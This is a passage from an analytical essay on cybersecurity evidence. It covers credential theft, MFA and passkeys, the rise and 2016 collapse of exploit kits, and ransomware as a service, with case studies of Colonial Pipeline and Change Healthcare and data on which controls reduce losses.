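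23andMe made emailed login codes compulsory in November 2023 for customers without a stronger second login step. NIST's current rules do not accept email as a second step, partly because a password alone may open the mailbox. An emailed code does little to protect a customer who uses the same password for 23andMe and email if the attacker checks the mailbox, although bots in Google's data never got past such codes. The ICO (2025), the British regulator, fined 23andMe £2.31 million, about £15 for each of the 155,592 British residents affected.

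The attacks on customers of Snowflake, which hosts databases for other companies, began on 14 April 2024. Snowflake and Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, warned roughly 165 organisations. SecurityWeek quoted Mandiant as saying it had traced every case it handled to a customer's stolen login and none to a breach of Snowflake. Cybersecurity Dive reported that infostealers, malicious programs that collect passwords from infected computers, had stolen most of the logins, some as early as November 2020.

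The attackers logged in to each account with its own password, so this was not credential stuffing in the strict sense, and using a different password for each service would not have helped. MFA would have stopped a plain password login, but the affected accounts did not have it. TechTarget quoted Mandiant as saying that many customers had not changed the passwords for as long as four years and had not limited logins to trusted networks.

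The old advice to change passwords regularly would have worked in this case, which is a point against NIST's current standard forbidding scheduled changes. NIST instead requires a change when there is evidence of theft. That is easier on users, but it protects them only if someone is looking for the evidence, and in this case nobody acted on it for up to four years.

The victims of both breaches were not using MFA, so the breaches are not evidence against it as a control. MFA had been in Australia's Essential Eight since 2017. Both attackers got in because the service provider had made MFA optional for customers, despite its proven value. After the attacks, CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies potentially exposed in Snowflake-related attacks* reported that Snowflake said it was working on a plan to require MFA.

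### Relayed logins and passkeys

As more accounts required a second proof of identity, attackers looked for ways to obtain it. In a relayed login, the victim opens a fake page that passes everything on to the real website. The victim types the password, the real site sends a code, and the victim types that too. The code is genuine and has not expired, so the real site accepts it and logs the attacker in.

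This probably explains most of the phishers' successes in Google's study. They passed 4% of the challenges that used text codes but only 1% of those that used phone prompts. Doerfler and her colleagues suggest that prompts did better because they show the login's location and type of device, so an alert user can refuse. Some attackers send repeated requests until a tired user approves one, and NIST no longer accepts prompts that users can approve with just a tap. Milka, a Google engineer, described evidence that attackers had also begun to collect details that make a login look like the owner's.

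Passkeys and security keys provide phishing-resistant MFA, which means the victim has no password or code to give away. When someone registers with a website, their phone, computer or security key creates two linked numbers. The website gets the public one, and the private one stays with the user. At login, the website sends a random challenge, the browser checks which site is asking, and the device signs the challenge with the private number. A fake page has a different address, so the device has no private number for it and the attacker gets nothing to relay.

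Security keys prevent credential stuffing because they use a different cryptographic key for every website, so attackers have no reused credential to try. A thief who steals a website's list of public keys can't log in with them. In Google's study, security keys stopped every phishing attempt and both targeted attacks on accounts that used them, although the phishing sample was so small that its margin of error was 28 percentage points.

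Login rules have changed faster than most users' habits. Since July 2025 NIST has required services at its middle security level to offer at least one phishing-resistant login method, and US federal agencies must make their own staff use one. Passkeys that sync between a person's devices qualify at that level but not at the highest, because a private key that can be copied off a device is easier to steal. Customers of ordinary services don't have to use the phishing-resistant method, and at 23andMe one customer in 500 used the MFA app the company offered.

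### Stolen sessions

After a successful login, the website gives the browser a session secret so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every page. The secret is a long random value that the browser sends with each later request. Anyone who has a copy of it can impersonate the user.

An infostealer on the victim's computer can copy the session secret along with saved passwords. A passkey doesn't protect against this, because the session secret proves that the owner has already logged in. The attacker can use the stolen secret without the passkey until the session ends.

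Shorter sessions limit the damage from a stolen session. NIST recommends a new login at least every 30 days at its lowest level of security, every 24 hours at the middle level and every 12 hours at the highest, with shorter limits for idle sessions. At the middle level, a stolen session would work for a day at most, but malware still on the machine can copy the next one. Even a company with strong login controls can lose an account through an employee's infected laptop at home. The baseline control against this theft is malware protection on the computer, along with updates and limits on what staff can install.

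### How often attackers still use stolen passwords

The American telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly study of data breaches. The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). For the first time in the study's 19 years, stolen credentials were not the most common way in. Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier (Infosecurity Magazine, *Verizon DBIR*), and by abusing credentials in 13% (Underhill, 2026, *2026 Verizon DBIR*).

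The 13% counts only breaches in which stolen credentials were the first recorded step. Attackers used stolen credentials at some point in 39% of breaches, according to a summary of Verizon's data by Passwork, a company that sells password software. In about a quarter of all breaches, the intruder got in some other way and used someone's login later, as NotPetya had done automatically in 2017. Because the 13% is a share of all breaches, it would fall if break-ins through software flaws multiplied, even if defenders stopped no more stolen logins than before.

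Credentials continue to leak. SpyCloud's *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* gives a median of 7 credential leaks a year for small organisations and 20 for larger ones. Criminals sell access to an ordinary company account for around $700 and to an administrator's account for around $1,300, and their buyers include ransomware gangs.

The evidence best supports the view that credential stuffing, in the narrow sense, has been contained at providers that check every user's logins by default. The measurements come from Google. Elsewhere, the outcome depends on the website. In Google's 2019 data, more than 3% of logins used a leaked username and password at 6% of the busiest sites and 15% of the smaller ones. Smaller sites have less money for login challenges and have usually let customers use a password alone.

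## Exploit kits

From about 2006, criminals could buy or rent exploit kits to install infostealers and other malware on people's computers. An exploit kit ran on a web server, examined each visitor's browser, chose an exploit that matched it, and installed the malware the customer had supplied. Visitors did not have to click on anything; loading a news page was enough if attackers had hacked the site or placed a malicious advertisement on it.

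The kits attacked both the browser and its plug-ins, the add-on programs that played video and games or displayed documents inside a page. Two of the best-known plug-ins were Adobe's Flash and Oracle's Java. Each plug-in had its own flaws and updates, so someone with a new browser could still be running an old copy of Flash. The remedy was to install the patches, which official advice had told home users to do since 2001.

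### A trade with specialists

*Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard et al., 2012) described how criminals had divided the work. Some hacked websites and sold the visitor traffic, others wrote the kits, and customers supplied their own malware. Early kits were sold like ordinary software. A licence for the Phoenix kit cost $400 in 2009 and at least $2,200 by the time of the study. Blackhole's developer instead rented out ready-made servers for up to $500 a month and handled the web addresses and new exploits. Other services sold completed infections and paid website owners between $0.80 and $3.00 per thousand visitors.

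Screenshots of Blackhole's control panel showed that it infected 9 to 14% of visitors. A service that paid $3 per thousand visitors and infected 9% of them would have spent about three cents on visitors for each infected computer.

To find out what the kits installed, the researchers took about 77,000 malicious links from Google's Safe Browsing system, which visits suspicious pages and records what they do to the browser. They also collected malware by repeatedly visiting known Blackhole and Phoenix pages, then ran more than 10,000 samples on isolated Windows machines. They grouped the samples by behaviour, such as the addresses they contacted or the windows they opened. The kits and similar pages were spreading at least 32 families of malware, mostly programs that stole information, sold fake antivirus software or installed other malware.

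Blackhole ran on 29% of the web domains that delivered the malware. Its real share was probably higher, because for another 45% the link pointed straight to a malware file and the researchers could not tell whether a kit was involved. Excluding those domains, Blackhole's share was slightly more than half.

Blocking the attack domains was difficult because half of them were in use for less than 2.5 hours, whereas the hacked websites that sent visitors to them had typically been active for 44 days. Google directly flagged 22% of the attack domains, mostly longer-lived ones, and typically after they had received visitors for 17 hours. Grier and his co-authors expected removing a single kit to have little effect, since "a multitude of kits can take its place".

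### Blackhole and Angler

Russian police arrested Blackhole's author, Dmitry Fedotov, in October 2013, which tested that prediction. The kit had first appeared in 2010. According to Krebs on Security (2013), the security firm Group-IB said Fedotov had more than 1,000 customers and earned $50,000 a month. At $500 each, 1,000 customers would have paid $500,000 a month, so most of them cannot have been renting at the same time. Malwarebytes' *Blackhole exploit kit author reportedly arrested, changes already noticeable* (2013) reported that a service that disguised the kit's code went offline as news of the arrest spread. A Moscow court sentenced Fedotov to seven years in April 2016 (Krebs on Security (2016)).

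The trade recovered quickly. One of Fedotov's partners, who had been buying exploits for a more exclusive $10,000-a-month kit, offered $450,000 for browser and plug-in flaws to build a new one. The Lurk group, which robbed Russian banks and companies, had already built the Angler kit for its own use and began renting it out in late 2013. Kaspersky's *Angler by Lurk* (2016) suggests that the gang needed the income because banking software had become harder to steal from.

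By 2015, Angler accounted for more than 57% of recorded exploit kit incidents, according to Trend Micro figures in Dark Reading's *Exploit Kit-Based Attacks Decline Dramatically* (2017). Biasini, of the network company Cisco, used data from July 2015 to trace about half of Angler's activity to one operator, who targeted up to 90,000 people a day. Cisco estimated that this operator earned more than $30 million a year from ransomware.

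### The collapse of 2016

Trend Micro counted 27 million kit attacks in 2015 and 8.8 million in 2016. The fall within 2016 was steeper. By May, kit activity was 94% below its January high, and in early 2017 it was still at roughly a tenth of its level a year before, according to Proofpoint's *Where are the exploits of yesteryear?* (2017). Angler's traffic dropped sharply from mid-May 2016, and nobody saw the kit after 7 June, according to Proofpoint's *Is Angler EK Sleeping with the Fishes?* (2016).

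Several possible causes fall too early or too late to explain the collapse on their own.

| Event | Date | Kit activity |
|---|---|---|
| Google releases Chrome, with silent updates and a sandbox | 2008 | Grew for about seven more years |
| Arrest of Blackhole's author | October 2013 | Moved to Angler and other kits |
| Chrome stops running Java and Silverlight | April to September 2015 | Collapsed within about a year |
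| Locky ransomware begins to spread by email | February 2016 | Collapsed in the following months |
| Russia announces the Lurk arrests | End of May 2016 | Had already fallen by about 94% |
| Chrome begins to ask users before running Flash | December 2016 | Was already at a low level |
| Adobe ends support for Flash | December 2020 | Had been low for four years |

### Arrests

Russian authorities announced that they had arrested 50 people over Lurk, according to Softpedia's *Angler EK was a small part of the huge Lurk infrastructure* (2016). Angler disappeared about a week later. The arrests are the most plausible reason it stopped, although its decline began before the announcement. Police may have made some arrests earlier, or the gang may have noticed that arrests were coming.

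They explain the other kits less well. Nuclear shut down a month before Angler, while researchers were probing its servers (Cimpanu (2016)). Neutrino took over many of Angler's customers, then stopped in September after Cisco and the web hosting company GoDaddy had closed many of the advertising campaigns that sent it victims, according to an article on Proofpoint's website. RIG, the leading remaining kit, never came close to Angler's volume.

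The 2013 arrest also removed the market leader, but within two years the trade was larger than before. After the 2016 arrest, customers again had other kits to turn to, yet activity stayed low, so something else must have changed between the two arrests.

### Silent updates

Duebendorfer and Frei (2009), in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, measured how quickly people received new versions of four browsers. For 21 days after each release, they counted daily visitors to Google's servers by the version number that browsers send with each request. Chrome checked for updates every five hours and installed them without asking, and they took effect when the user next restarted the browser. Firefox asked for one click. Opera sent users to a website to reinstall the program, which took about ten decisions.

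| Browser | How it updated | Users on the newest version after 21 days | Users still behind, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Silently | 97% | 30 |
| Firefox | One click | 85% | 150 |
| Safari | With the operating system's updates | 53% | 470 |
| Opera | Reinstallation by hand | 24% | 760 |

These are the best results for each browser. An exploit for a flaw that the makers had fixed three weeks earlier could have worked on 25 times as many Opera users as Chrome users. Opera's users had chosen to install an uncommon browser, so it is unlikely that they cared that much less about their computers. The main difference was how much each maker required users to do to update. Some people wrote to the researchers that they avoided updates because updates interrupted their work or broke things.

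Duebendorfer worked for Google, but the method is simple and the gaps are too large for small errors to explain. The bigger limitation is that the study covered neither Internet Explorer, which did not reveal its exact version, nor plug-ins, and kits concentrated on both. Chrome began to include Flash in 2010 and update it with the browser, but no comparable measurement shows how quickly users of other browsers received Flash patches.

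Faster patching hurt exploit kits more because exploits were expensive than because visitors were. If Cisco's estimates are right, the largest Angler operator earned at least 90 cents per person targeted, while the services of 2012 paid at most a third of a cent per visitor. Angler's operators probably paid more for good traffic, but even a 90% drop in infections would have left room for profit. Kit authors, however, had to find or buy new exploits whenever the old ones stopped working. An exploit that infects one visitor in ten for six months can earn back a six-figure price, but one that stops working on most computers within weeks has much less time to do so.

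Recorded Future's *New Kit, Same Player* found that none of the ten flaws that exploit kits used most in 2015 were still in the top ten in 2016. Proofpoint attributes kits' 2015 peak to a steady supply of exploits that arrived close to the patch or even before it. By 12 May 2017, a year had passed since the last patch for a flaw used in a kit, so almost any up-to-date computer was safe from commercial kits. Proofpoint also noted that many kits did better in countries where people often ran pirated copies of Windows, which did not receive regular updates.

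The arrests may have contributed to the shortage of new exploits by removing some of the people best able to obtain them. Angler was often among the first kits to attack a new flaw, according to Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. The 2015 peak was also partly due to luck. That summer someone leaked the files of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spying software, and the files revealed an unpatched flaw in Flash.

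### Sandboxes and the end of Flash

A sandbox limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer. An attacker who takes over a sandboxed browser still needs a second flaw to escape the sandbox and install malware. Chrome had a sandbox from its launch in 2008, and Google put Flash into a stronger one on Windows in 2012. Exploit kits continued to grow because many people used other browsers. From 2015, Angler's developers concentrated on Flash, Internet Explorer and Silverlight, Microsoft's rival to Flash. Chrome was by then the most widely used browser, so its absence from that list suggests that its protections worked.

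Browser makers also began to remove plug-ins. Chrome stopped running Java and Silverlight during 2015. Six of the ten flaws that kits used most in 2016 were still in Flash, which Adobe withdrew only at the end of 2020, too late to have caused the collapse. Its withdrawal may well have prevented a recovery, because every user lost the component at the same time, including those who had never installed a patch.

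### The move to email

Criminals who stopped using exploit kits continued to commit crimes by other means. In the third quarter of 2016, Locky ransomware accounted for 97% of malicious email attachments (Softpedia, 2016), but this figure is weak evidence of how many gangs had switched from kits to email.

Ransomware alone is a poor explanation for the collapse of exploit kits, since gangs also used kits to spread it. Angler delivered the ransomware CryptXXX, and a good payload made each infected computer more valuable. As exploits became scarcer, email was the obvious alternative. A message that persuades someone to open a document and allow its macros to run needs no new exploit, so patches don't make it less effective. Palo Alto Networks' *Decline in Rig Exploit Kit* showed that RIG declined from April 2017 after two large campaigns stopped using kits.

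Good hygiene therefore only partly explains the end of exploit kits. Patching was the control that worked, but users had been told to patch for 15 years, and nothing suggests that they became more diligent. In mid-2008, 45% of internet users had an outdated browser, and the improvement since then came mainly from browser makers installing updates without asking. The verdict that fits best is absorption once patching became the default. The arrests probably made the collapse more abrupt, and Flash was retired only afterwards. The harm from kits fell to a low level, although some of it continued by email.

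### What remains of the technique

Some kits survived because gangs kept them for their own use. A gang that uses its own kit against chosen targets barely appears in security companies' counts, as Jon Clay of Trend Micro warned in 2017. Even so, Google reported that detected attacks on browsers fell to historical lows in 2025, while 48% of the zero-days that attackers used that year were in products for businesses.

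Criminals still use hacked websites, but they now often rely on visitors to run the malicious code themselves. In a ClickFix attack, a page shows a fake error or security check and persuades the visitor to run a command that installs malware. Microsoft's Defender Experts team traced 47% of its initial break-in cases in 2025 to this trick (The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026)). A fully patched browser doesn't stop the attack, but limits on what ordinary accounts may run could, and the baseline already included them.

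Exploit kits in the old sense have reappeared on phones. Coruna, a kit with 23 iPhone exploits, passed from surveillance companies to state hackers and then to criminals, according to the mobile security firm iVerify, which called its use the first observed mass exploitation of iPhones (The Hacker News, 2026). Another kit, DarkSword, became public in March 2026, and a newer version was on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week. *An Instagram ad was all it took* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a case in which the attack began when an Instagram ad loaded.

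Exploit kits still get visitors much as they did in 2012. A traffic seller known as DeadTag bought an expired web address that online shops still loaded code from, and redirected some of the shops' customers to a page with DarkSword. Thousands of websites, with an estimated 135 million visits a month in total, loaded code from more than 660 such addresses in DeadTag's wider network. Nobody has published a count of infected phones. The page attacked only iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7.2, so phones with newer versions were not targets.

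In late August 2026, espionage groups began using BlueMoon, an exploit kit that worked against the newest version of Chrome. Four groups adopted it within 12 days, and researchers suspect that its developers used AI to build it (Paganini, 2026, *Four Nation-State Actors Used the Same Chrome Zero-Day Exploit Kit*). According to Proofpoint (2026), the kit also needed a flaw found only in older versions of Windows to take over the computer. Users with a current version of Windows therefore had some protection even before Google fixed the browser.

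## Ransomware as a service

Ransomware as a service extended the rental model of exploit kits, which covered one stage of an attack, to almost the whole crime. Developers write the ransomware, run the website where the victim negotiates, and collect the payment. Affiliates break into companies, install the ransomware, and split the ransom with the developers.

Early ransomware took less work. It reached people by email or through exploit kits, encrypted one computer and asked for a fixed sum. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright et al., 2025) cites research that traced about $16 million to 19,750 likely victims of early ransomware, roughly $800 each. By contrast, the average ransom payment reported by a firm of professional negotiators rose from $6,000 in the third quarter of 2018 to $1.13 million in the second quarter of 2025. Affiliates can demand such sums because they take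 over much of a company's network before they encrypt anything. The extra income made it worthwhile for people to spread through networks by hand, which WannaCry had done automatically.

### How the trade divides the work

The developers' share of the ransom varies. DarkSide, a group active in 2020 and 2021, took 25% of ransoms below $500,000 and 10% of those above $5 million, according to the security firm Mandiant. American prosecutors say the developer of LockBit, the busiest service for several years, took 20%. Chats leaked from the Conti group in 2022 showed that it had salaried staff and managers who recruited them.

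Access brokers get into companies and sell the way in, often a working login. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted about $14 million in payments to brokers in 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. That is less than 2% of the roughly $820 million that ransomware gangs received. The SANS Institute puts the brokers' income in 2020 at around $1 million. As supply grew, the average price of access to a victim fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime prevention firm. The firm described a market flooded with access that is cheap but hard to use.

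At $439 each, access to 100 companies costs $43,900. The median ransom payment in 2025 was $59,565, and an affiliate who keeps 80% of it receives about $47,700, so a single payment from one of the 100 companies would cover the cost of access to all of them. The affiliate's main burden is the time it takes to turn a login into control of a network.

In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, Marcus Hutchins, who registered the WannaCry kill-switch domain, writes that automated campaigns often provide the first foothold, but human operators carry out most of the lateral movement. He thinks a fairly simple script could do it, since the routes through most company networks are similar, and that gangs haven't bothered because they already succeed often enough. Hutchins has seen the inside of several large criminal operations, but he offers this as a belief and gives no count of automated and manual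 intrusions.

The techniques are old as well. Meurs and his co-authors cite industry reports in which most incidents begin with stolen credentials. Ransomware as a service made malware, logins and payment handling cheap to buy in bulk, but paid workers still carried out the intrusions.

### Colonial Pipeline

On 7 May 2021 staff at Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the American east coast, found a ransom note on the company's office network. An affiliate of DarkSide had encrypted data on the network. Colonial shut down the pipeline as a precaution and did not restart it until 12 May. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of filling stations ran dry.

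Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told a Senate committee the next month that the attackers had got in through an old remote-access account that nobody was supposed to be using. The account required only a password. Blount said the password was complicated, but Mandiant, which investigated the break-in, found it in a batch of leaked passwords.

Colonial paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. The decryption tool it received was so slow that the company also restored systems from its own backups. A month later the FBI seized 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin, or 85%. DarkSide's terms gave affiliates the same share of a ransom of that size, so the developers' cut had probably already gone elsewhere.

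MFA would have stopped a login that used only the password. Australia had put it in the Essential Eight in 2017, but in the United States the CIS Controls made it part of their minimum for remote access only in the month of the attack. By a strict reading, then, MFA was only just becoming a baseline control in Colonial's country.

### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, handles about 15 billion medical transactions a year, such as insurance claims and prescriptions. On 12 February 2024, an affiliate of the ALPHV group, also called BlackCat, used stolen credentials to log in to a remote access portal that had no multi-factor authentication. The intruder spent nine days moving through the network and copying data, then encrypted the systems on 21 February.

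Pharmacies could not check patients' insurance, and hospitals could not submit claims. In an American Hospital Association survey, 94% of hospitals reported financial damage and 74% reported effects on patient care. UnitedHealth put its 2024 costs at about $3 billion. The stolen data included information on about 190 million people.

Andrew Witty, UnitedHealth's chief executive, told Congress that company policy required MFA on every system reachable from outside. Change had joined the group in 2022, and some of its older systems did not yet comply. Witty also said the attack had locked Change's backups, which was a main reason for the slow recovery.

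Each company lacked MFA on a remote login that it had overlooked or not yet upgraded. Buying MFA would not have helped either company without a complete list of the ways into its network. In each case, the damage spread across the country because so many others depended on one company's systems, and the drivers and pharmacists affected had no control over its logins.

### Backups and the threat to publish

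Backups are the obvious answer to encryption, and one of only two controls that appear in the official guidance of all 41 countries in a study that Meurs and colleagues cite. Their own data allow a test of how well backups work. They combined 525 attacks reported to the Dutch police between 2019 and the start of 2023 with 116 handled by an incident response firm. Removing duplicates, failed attempts and attacks on individuals left 481 attacks on organisations. About one in four of these victims (119) paid the ransom.

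Victims with fully recoverable backups were up to 27.4 times less likely to negotiate or pay than victims with no backups, according to an earlier analysis of Dutch cases reported in University of Twente's *UT maps decision making processes of victims of ransomware*. At that ratio, if half of the victims without backups paid, fewer than two in a hundred of those with fully recoverable backups would.

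Careful firms may keep better backups and also cope better in other ways, which would exaggerate the effect of backups. The Dutch data allow a partial check. Victims whose backups were incomplete or ruined by the attack had also taken the trouble to make copies, yet they were no less likely to pay than victims with no backups. This suggests that having a working backup matters more than being careful. The check is imperfect because an attacker who can destroy backups has usually got further into the network. The sample also leans towards larger firms, since only about 40% of victims report to the Dutch police.

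The records did not show why backups failed. Attackers often find and delete backups, but backups can also be out of date or take too long to restore. Official guidance favours keeping copies off site, yet Meurs and his co-authors cite an industry study in which off-site copies failed more often than cloud backups, perhaps because they are harder to maintain. In a survey by the security firm Sophos, the median recovery cost was $3 million for victims whose backups the attackers had compromised and $375,000 for the others. Sophos acknowledges in *The impact of compromised backups on ransomware outcomes* that poorly protected backups may also be a sign of generally weaker defences.

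Backups let victims restore encrypted files without paying, so gangs also threatened to publish the files. In late 2019 a group called Maze began copying files before encrypting them and publishing them if the victim refused to pay. Most large groups followed and set up leak sites that name victims and release their data.

In the earlier Dutch analysis, victims whose data was stolen paid up to 5.5 times as much as other victims, but did not pay more often. Computer Weekly, reporting on Meurs's research, puts the average cost of such incidents at €2.1 million. Some gangs no longer encrypt anything. Unit 42's *Out of the Crypt* reports encryption in 78% of the extortion cases the firm handled in 2025, down from around 90% or more in earlier years.

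Victims who pay for a decryption key can test whether it works. Of the 119 Dutch victims who paid, three received no key, eight received one that was late or worked only partly, and nine faced a further demand. When victims pay to have stolen data deleted, they have only the attackers' promise. UnitedHealth paid $22 million in bitcoin, but ALPHV's operators kept all of it and disappeared, leaving the unpaid affiliate with the data. Weeks later another group, RansomHub, demanded money for the same files. When British police seized LockBit's servers, they found data from victims who had paid to have it deleted.

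The only measures that help against the publication of stolen data are keeping intruders out and limiting both how much any one account can read and how long old records stay on the network. Preventing entry and lateral movement therefore matters more than it did when ransomware only encrypted files.

### The first half hour

MFA and prompt patching close the most common ways in. Intruders still sometimes get through, and the outcome then depends largely on time. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, put the average breakout time of criminal intruders at 29 minutes in 2025, with the fastest at 27 seconds. Kiteworks' *CrowdStrike Drops Its 2026 Global Threat Report* gives averages of 98 minutes in 2021 and 48 minutes in 2024, and mentions one case in which data began to leave the network within four minutes.

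These averages can cover only intruders who moved beyond the first machine, so they do not show how often a break-in stops there. CrowdStrike also sells products that detect intruders. Its press release credits AI with the acceleration, but Hutchins points out that breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The decline in minutes appears steady, at about 17 a year from 2021 to 2024 and 19 in 2025, but the percentage drop was largest in 2025, at 40% compared with roughly 21% a year over the previous three years.

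Few organisations can respond in half an hour. Security software raises an alert, and an analyst checks whether it is a false alarm and, if not, declares an incident. Other staff then review it, and often a different department has to disconnect the machine and lock the account. Hutchins writes that this sequence can take days. Faster analysis alone does not solve the problem, because if disconnecting the machine takes 30 minutes, the average intruder has already moved to another one, even if the analyst decides instantly.

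Companies also hesitate to interrupt work. Analysts may have a backlog of false alarms, and changing a stolen password can break services that depend on it. If the password stays valid, cleaning the first laptop achieves little because the intruder is already using the account elsewhere.

Hutchins recommends automatic isolation for alerts that are rarely false alarms, such as those for an attempt to copy stored credentials. Most endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which monitor laptops and servers for signs of an intrusion, can immediately disconnect a machine and lock an account. An employee wrongly cut off loses some working time, but this does much less harm than an attack that stops the whole company from working.

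Other measures, such as segmentation, work before any alert. A different administrator password on each machine makes a stolen one useless elsewhere. An intruder who finds no route to other machines has to look for one, however fast the tools run. The Dutch cases include seven victims who were attacked again, usually more than a year later, and paid the ransom in the later attack. Most of them said they had no segmentation, which had let the attackers find and destroy the backups.

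### Do the controls reduce losses?

A 2015 laboratory evaluation found that the five British Cyber Essentials controls mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities tested, and that none were mitigated without the controls. Laboratory testing avoids the problem that careful firms may be more likely to adopt the controls, but this evaluation counted vulnerabilities, not losses.

Insurance claims are a closer measure of losses. Britain's science ministry, DSIT, reported in its *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than organisations with the same insurance policy and no certificate. A later NCSC blog post, Anne W's *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, gave a figure of 92%, which came from the company that provides the certificate's free insurance. The post doesn't give the number of firms or claims, and if claims are rare, a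 few more or fewer could shift the percentage.

Firms that seek a certificate may have been safer to begin with. The ministry's survey of 606 past and present certificate holders and 516 firms that had never held one supports this. Certificate holders thought they would very likely have applied the controls without it, and rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 for the others. However, 35% of holders first certified mainly because government contracts required it, so many of them did not certify voluntarily.

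Selection may explain part of the gap in claims, but probably not all of it. As a rough example, if certified firms would have made half as many claims as uncertified firms even without the controls, they would have made 50 for every 100 made by an equal number of uncertified firms. They actually made 20, so the controls would have cut their claims by 60%. For selection to explain the whole gap, certified firms would have had to make only a fifth as many claims without the controls, or less than a twelfth on the 92% figure. Good habits alone seem unlikely to make that much difference, since they consist largely of the same controls.

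A case with less self-selection gives a similar result. According to the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs*, a firm saw about 80% fewer incidents after it made certification compulsory for its partner firms. However, this compares two periods without a control group, so a general fall in attacks or a change in reporting could account for part of the drop.

The insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared individual controls in *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*. Its analysts matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with American claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, they divided the probability of an incident among firms without it by the probability among firms with it. A ratio of 2 means that firms without the control had twice the risk.

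Even a control with a high ratio can prevent few additional incidents if nearly all firms already have it. If a share *s* of firms has the control and the ratio is R, universal adoption would remove 1 − 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)R) of all incidents, assuming the control causes the whole difference.

| Control | Ratio | Firms that had it | Incidents avoided if all firms adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic enforcement of secure settings | 5.58 | 96% | 15% |
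| Tool to manage administrator rights on computers | 2.92 | 35% | 56% |
| Advanced security software on computers | 2.23 | 82% | 18% |
| Target of 7 days to patch high-severity flaws | 2.19 | 24% | 47% |
| Target of 7 days to patch critical flaws | 1.57 | 53% | 21% |

The last column gives upper limits, and its rows cannot be added together, because Marsh McLennan tested each control separately and firms with one control tend to have others. The ratio for secure settings depends on the 4% of firms that lacked them, which may have neglected much else. Even so, the table suggests that most of the remaining benefit lies in limiting administrator rights and patching quickly, which firms find tedious.

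MFA looks weak in these data. Firms that required it for remote access, for administrators and for sensitive data had a ratio of 1.44, or about 31% less risk than other firms. Microsoft's researchers found that it reduced the risk for a single account by 99%. The two results are consistent if intruders need only one unprotected login, as at Colonial and Change, or can get in without a login.

The ratio for MFA on administrator accounts alone was 0.85, so firms with it had more incidents than firms without it. MFA does not cause break-ins. A likelier reason is that firms often buy protection after an attack, which raises the incident rate among protected firms. Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, describe this pattern as common in the available data. Woods and Böhme, in *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk, warn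 that simple correlations between security and harm give spurious results. This bias makes controls look less effective, but careful firms are also more likely to adopt controls, which makes them look more effective. Nobody knows which bias is stronger in the Marsh data.

The ranking also changes as controls spread. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that firms that rehearsed their breach response were 13% less likely to suffer a serious incident. Each additional 25 percentage points of computers covered by EDR was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. If these reductions compound, extending coverage from a quarter of computers to all of them would lower the likelihood by 27%. MFA is now nearly universal and distinguishes firms less than it did, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025), but firms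 with phishing-resistant versions did 9% better than firms with weaker ones.

Woods and Seymour (2023), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed studies that measured the effect of security controls. Reducing the number of systems exposed to the internet consistently ranked first for effectiveness, and frequent patching ranked second. The studies have different biases, so their agreement is stronger evidence than any single study's estimate. Basic controls therefore probably reduce losses substantially, though the exact percentage is uncertain.

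### Takedowns, sanctions and payment bans

Police can attack the services that affiliates depend on. In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners seized LockBit's servers and used the gang's leak page to publish what they had learned. LockBit's operator opened a new page within days. In May the United States, Britain and Australia named the operator as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and imposed sanctions on him. The agency said LockBit's affiliates had dropped from 194 to 69 and its monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%. The group released a new version of its ransomware in 2025, but other services had taken over much of its business. In the first half of 2026, Akira, Qilin and INC Ransom accounted for more than a third of the cases that the response firm Arete handled.

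*What To Do Against Ransomware?*, by Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, covers 12,250 victims whom 134 groups named on leak pages between February 2020 and March 2024, and 29 interventions by police, governments or security companies. Of 17 groups with an active leak page at the time of an intervention, seven stopped, eight continued and two took a new name. The groups that continued usually named fewer victims afterwards. The seizure of a leak page was the measure most often followed by a group's end, although nine of the 13 experts interviewed for the study had expected it to be merely symbolic.

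Seven of the 17 brands closed, but some of them would probably have done so without police action because ransomware brands are short-lived. The same paper cites an average lifespan of 70 days in 2022, down from 265 in 2020. The count also covers only brands, and an affiliate whose service closes can join another, as happened after ALPHV's operators disappeared with UnitedHealth's ransom payment.

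Sanctions also affect victims, because paying a person on a sanctions list can be illegal. The United States sanctioned Evil Corp, a Russian group, in December 2019. The group then changed the name of its ransomware several times, and Mandiant concluded in 2022 that some of its members had switched to LockBit. These changes suggest that the sanctions cost the group ransom payments, and the switch to LockBit shows how an affiliate can hide behind another group's brand.

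A ban on payment would go further. North Carolina and Florida have barred public bodies from paying, and in July 2025 the British government said it would ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. If gangs were sure of getting nothing, they would have less reason to attack. But many affiliates buy whatever access is on sale and may learn only after breaking in whether the victim is allowed to pay. Meurs and colleagues call a ban a "nuclear option" that would ruin victims without usable backups and might push gangs towards other ways of making money from stolen data. They prefer a tax or a legal cap on ransoms, which would let a victim truthfully tell the gang that it could not pay more. No country has yet tried a general ban for long enough to show whether it works.

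### More victims, fewer payers

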